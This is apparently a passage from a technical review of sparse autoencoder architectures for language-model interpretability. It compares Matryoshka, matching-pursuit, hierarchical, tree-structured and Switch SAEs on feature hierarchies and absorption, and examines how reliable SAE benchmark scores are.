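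The short prefix is itself an SAE with too few latents, so we should expect it to hedge. In the earlier calculation, with 20% other dogs and 5% labradors, a lone dog latent tilted 13 degrees towards "labrador". When the loss also includes the full dictionary's error, the best tilt falls to 7 degrees, so the design replaces a large distortion with a smaller one.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions, where a child feature could occur only with its parent and some siblings excluded one another. A standard SAE showed absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE's parent latent kept firing when a child was present, and its dictionary vectors closely matched the true directions. On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

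Nothing in this loss makes sibling features compete. "Labrador" and "poodle" would both come late in the order, and both could be active on the same input. The design handles overlap between a parent and its children, but whether the children exclude each other depends on the data.

### One latent at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that chooses latents in turn:

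1. Start with the whole activation as the *residual*, the part still unexplained.
2. Project the residual onto every dictionary vector and pick the latent with the largest projection.
3. Add that projection to the latent's value, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

Suppose the vectors for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vector for French is at right angles to both, and an activation contains Monday at strength 1 and French at strength 0.7.

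| | Monday | Tuesday | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scores | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Scores after subtracting Monday | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

A top-2 SAE that used its dictionary vectors as encoder weights would keep Monday and Tuesday and drop French, whereas matching pursuit keeps Monday and French. Choosing Monday removes the evidence for Tuesday, because their vectors are similar, but not the evidence for French. So latents compete within a group and overlap across groups without anyone listing the groups, as long as features have similar vectors within a group and dissimilar vectors across groups.

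Costa and colleagues considered a related geometry from the simplex theory, *conditional orthogonality*, in which features at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal but features within a level are not. After each step of matching pursuit, the residual is exactly orthogonal to the vector just chosen and, in practice, nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones. On a synthetic tree in which they varied the similarity between siblings, only the matching-pursuit SAE reproduced both the similarity within levels and the orthogonality between them. Each extra step can only reduce the error, so users can also stop early or continue without retraining.

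Results on a language model were less encouraging. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best, but it did worse than a plain top-k SAE on feature splitting and absorption, and its latents were more similar to one another.

### One child per parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, come closest to building the grouped code directly. Their hierarchical SAE has two levels:

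1. A top-k SAE picks the 32 strongest high-level latents, the parents.
2. Each parent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 children, which looks at the activation through a projection onto four or eight dimensions.
3. Each active parent keeps only its strongest child. The children of inactive parents stay off.
4. The reconstruction adds up the vectors of the active parents and the winning children.

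Several parents can be active at once, but only one child of each parent can be. If 32 parents are active and each has 16 children, there are 16^32 possible combinations of active children, or about 3 × 10^38.

In some of the groups that the method found in Gemma 2 2B, the children look like real alternatives. A latent for question words had children for "what", "where" and "who", and a latent for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. In other groups, the children don't look like alternatives. For example, the children of an "airports" latent included latents for US airports, the word "airport" and airport size. A text about the size of a US airport could involve all three, but the rule keeps only one. The method treats the children of every parent as alternatives, and nothing in the training checks whether they are.

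Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from Wikipedia text. It reconstructed activations much better than a top-k SAE with the same number of high-level latents, though it can have 64 latents active at once, compared with 32 for the top-k SAE. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test. To test for redundant latents, they translated English sentences into other languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 latents differed, compared with 9.8 for the top-k SAE. Separate latents for English and French full stops would raise this number, so the hierarchical SAE seems to share more latents between languages.

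Whether siblings exclude one another also affects whether their latents survive. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a penalty of λ for each latent that is on and asks when one parent latent is cheaper than the separate children. If k children are present, coding each one costs kλ. Using only the parent costs λ, plus an error of α² for each child, where α is the size of what a child adds to the parent. The parent is cheaper when

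λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The boundary is 2α² for two children present at once and 1.1α² for ten. A single child has no boundary, because swapping one latent for another saves nothing and adds an error. Exclusive children therefore don't merge in this way, and children that often occur together are the most susceptible. The formula compares only two pure codes, so it doesn't cover the absorption in the labrador example, where the parent latent switches off.

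Zhang looked for the predicted pattern in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, using families of related words from WordNet. In families set aside for testing, the gap between parent and child vectors followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Families with randomly assigned siblings did not produce correlations this strong.

### When the tree is wrong

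Muchane and colleagues attach child features to a parent from the start. In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, a child may fire only if its parent does, and from time to time training moves children that have stopped firing to parents that are often active or reconstruct poorly.

A parent that is on whenever its child is on may still be the wrong parent. Cao and colleagues found a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was always on, at least weakly, when a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was on. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, which made it a perfect parent for most of the others by this rule. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the vectors of both parent and child to point towards the child concept, as measured with a linear probe.

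Sibling latents in the Tree SAE fired together less than 3% of the time, although no rule prevents it. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that siblings cover different cases. But sparse latents rarely fire together anyway, so the low rate doesn't show that the concepts are exclusive. The tree's rigid structure also left many latents that never fire.

A child feature can also have two parents. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a toy model with 24 features. Eight have no parent, eight have one, and eight have two and can occur only when both are present. The table shows how many true directions each method found and for how many features it found exactly the right parents. HSAE, by Luo and colleagues, learns many separate trees.

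| Method | Directions found | No parent | One parent | Two parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 24 of 24 | – | – | – |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 of 24 | – | – | – |
| Tree SAE | 10 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| HSAE | 23 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| AG-SAE | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The zeros in the last column were inevitable, since a tree allows only one parent. The twos are more worrying, because a tree can represent those features correctly. HSAE found nearly every direction but still got most of the relations wrong, so finding good features doesn't guarantee grouping them correctly. The Tree SAE lost more than half of the directions that a plain SAE found, which suggests that a badly fitting structure can also damage the features.

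AG-SAE, Shen and colleagues' own design, compares whole sets of possible parents for each latent (the child), including the empty set. A set qualifies if its members are usually all on when the child is on, together they match the child's contribution better than any competing set, and the child still improves the reconstruction when the parents are on. The method then adjusts the dictionary to fit the chosen relations and repeats both steps until little changes.

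On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 18% of AG-SAE's latents had one parent, 5% had several, and about 65% had neither parents nor children. One latent for people who appeal a court ruling had three parents: appeal courts, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child was active. If most latents really are unrelated, a method that puts every latent into a group will create many groups whose members are unrelated.

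Which method appears to find the best relations depends on the test. On GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues counted the pairs that met both of their conditions, and the Tree SAE came first. On Gemma, Shen and colleagues checked whether relations held on new text, whether the child added anything, and whether a language model judged that the pair made sense. All three checks were passed by 70% of AG-SAE's relations, 51% of HSAE's and 19% of the Tree SAE's, the lowest of any method. Each design did best on a test close to its training objective.

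### One group at a time

Switch SAEs reverse the arrangement, so that groups exclude one another and latents overlap inside the winning group. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the latents among several small SAEs, the *experts*:

1. A router gives each expert a score for the activation and applies a softmax.
2. The expert with the largest share processes the activation, and the others do nothing.
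3. The chosen expert keeps its k largest latents and reconstructs the activation.
4. The SAE multiplies the result by the expert's share, so that the router also receives a gradient.

Running only one expert is meant to save computing time, but the design relies on a strong assumption that features in different experts don't occur together. If each weekday had its own expert, every expert would need its own latents for the ten languages and twenty topics. That makes 7 × 30 = 210 latents, where the grouped code needs 37. Mudide and colleagues acknowledge that however features are divided into clusters, some features from different clusters will occur together.

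In Switch SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, between 5 and 10% of dictionary vectors had a near-duplicate with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in an ordinary top-k SAE. There were fewer near-duplicates when more latents could be on. Switch SAEs also reconstructed activations worse than top-k SAEs with the same total number of latents, though the gap depended on where in the network the activations came from. At layer 8, a Switch SAE with eight experts explained 98.7% of the variance in the main stream of activations that runs between layers, compared with 98.9% for the top-k SAE. The gap was larger for the output of the MLP block, where the Switch SAE explained 73.3% and the top-k SAE 78.2%.

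The result reverses when Switch SAEs and top-k SAEs use the same amount of computation. Switch SAEs often matched the error of a top-k SAE with about a tenth of the computation, because they could have many more latents without needing more computation. Their latents were also about as easy for a language model to interpret. Someone who wants a good reconstruction may accept some latents being wasted on duplicates, but a researcher who switches off one copy of "French" would leave the others working.

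Another term in the loss pushes the router to send an equal number of activations to each expert. Real categories are rarely equal in size, so even if the router had learned to sort activations by language or topic, this term would push it to split common categories and combine rare ones.

### A large test with exclusive siblings

SynthSAEBench is the largest test with known features that includes this mixture of exclusion and overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso placed 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees and left the other 5,504 outside any tree. Each tree has a root with four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can occur only if its parent does, and when the random draw would turn on several siblings, one chosen at random stays on and the others switch off. Each tree of 85 features therefore has 86 possible states, because it is either off or on along a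 single path from the root to one of its features. Different trees can be on together. On average, 34 features are on at a time.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each on 200 million activations, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both F1 and MCC, although they reconstructed poorly. The best F1 of 0.88 mentioned earlier was theirs, still well below that of supervised probes.
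- Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were nearly equal on all three measures, and almost identical on F1 at L0 values of 20 and 25.

The near tie suggests that competing for a shared budget during training makes little difference here compared with learning a threshold for each latent. Changing L0 had a clearer effect. With more latents active, an SAE missed fewer true features but produced more false positives.

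Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more, and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more of it, but its F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that matching pursuit fits the accidental overlap between features. After subtracting the strongest latents, it can select any vector that happens to match what remains, and a true feature that isn't present may match as well as one that is.

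The benchmark also put matching pursuit at a disadvantage. The true directions are random, so siblings are no more similar to one another than to features from other trees, and choosing one sibling does little to suppress the rest. Matching pursuit might do better in a network that stored siblings in similar directions. The benchmark builds its activations as sums of single directions, so it excludes circles and other curved shapes.

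The larger gap for the question of exclusion is that none of the additional tests let siblings occur together. They varied the overlap between directions, the strength and pattern of correlations, how often features occur, how much their strength varies and how deep the trees are. So it isn't known whether exclusion helped or hurt the SAEs' performance. The software has a setting for exclusion at each parent, so the comparison would be easy to run. None of the five designs tested has a rule for groups. Muchane and colleagues' SAE, which allows one child per parent, would match the trees closely but wasn't tested. Matryoshka SAEs may have done best because they handle nesting well, which is separate from how they handle competition between siblings.

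### Do benchmarks track the truth?

Evidence for these designs on real language models comes mostly from indirect scores, and some of them are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection. One check used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, whose true quality he could calculate, and artificial versions of sparse probing and two other scores:

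- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for the others.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a probe on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted property are off.

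The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the true MCC, for features that the SAEs had enough latents to learn. A good score should have a correlation close to 1.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

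TPP comes closest to measuring whether an SAE separates competing features. In the artificial version, its classes were four mutually exclusive siblings from the same tree. At the usual setting of ten latents, TPP scores were unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1, so SAEs whose latents fired more accurately tended to score lower. SCR had a different fault. At the usual setting, it ranked Chanin's ideal SAE, which was made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

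On Gemma 2 2B, with 500 latents switched off, both scores also fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either score. These problems weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since Bussmann and colleagues relied on tests of this kind, which they call targeted concept erasure, as well as on probing. The problems don't affect their toy experiment. The audit left out the absorption score because that score measures one specific fault, not general quality, so the audit neither supports nor undermines the claims that Matryoshka, tree and hierarchical SAEs reduce absorption.

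Sparse probing was the most reliable metric, particularly a version with 113 datasets instead of five. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, this version's scores varied by about 0.2%, compared with 23% for TPP with 50 latents. But probing scores have a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly all of the 35 SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their true MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

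Small differences between designs are the hardest to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma, with three random seeds each, and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores differed reliably between the variants. Four of those seven measure reconstruction, and a wrong dictionary can score better on reconstruction than the true one.
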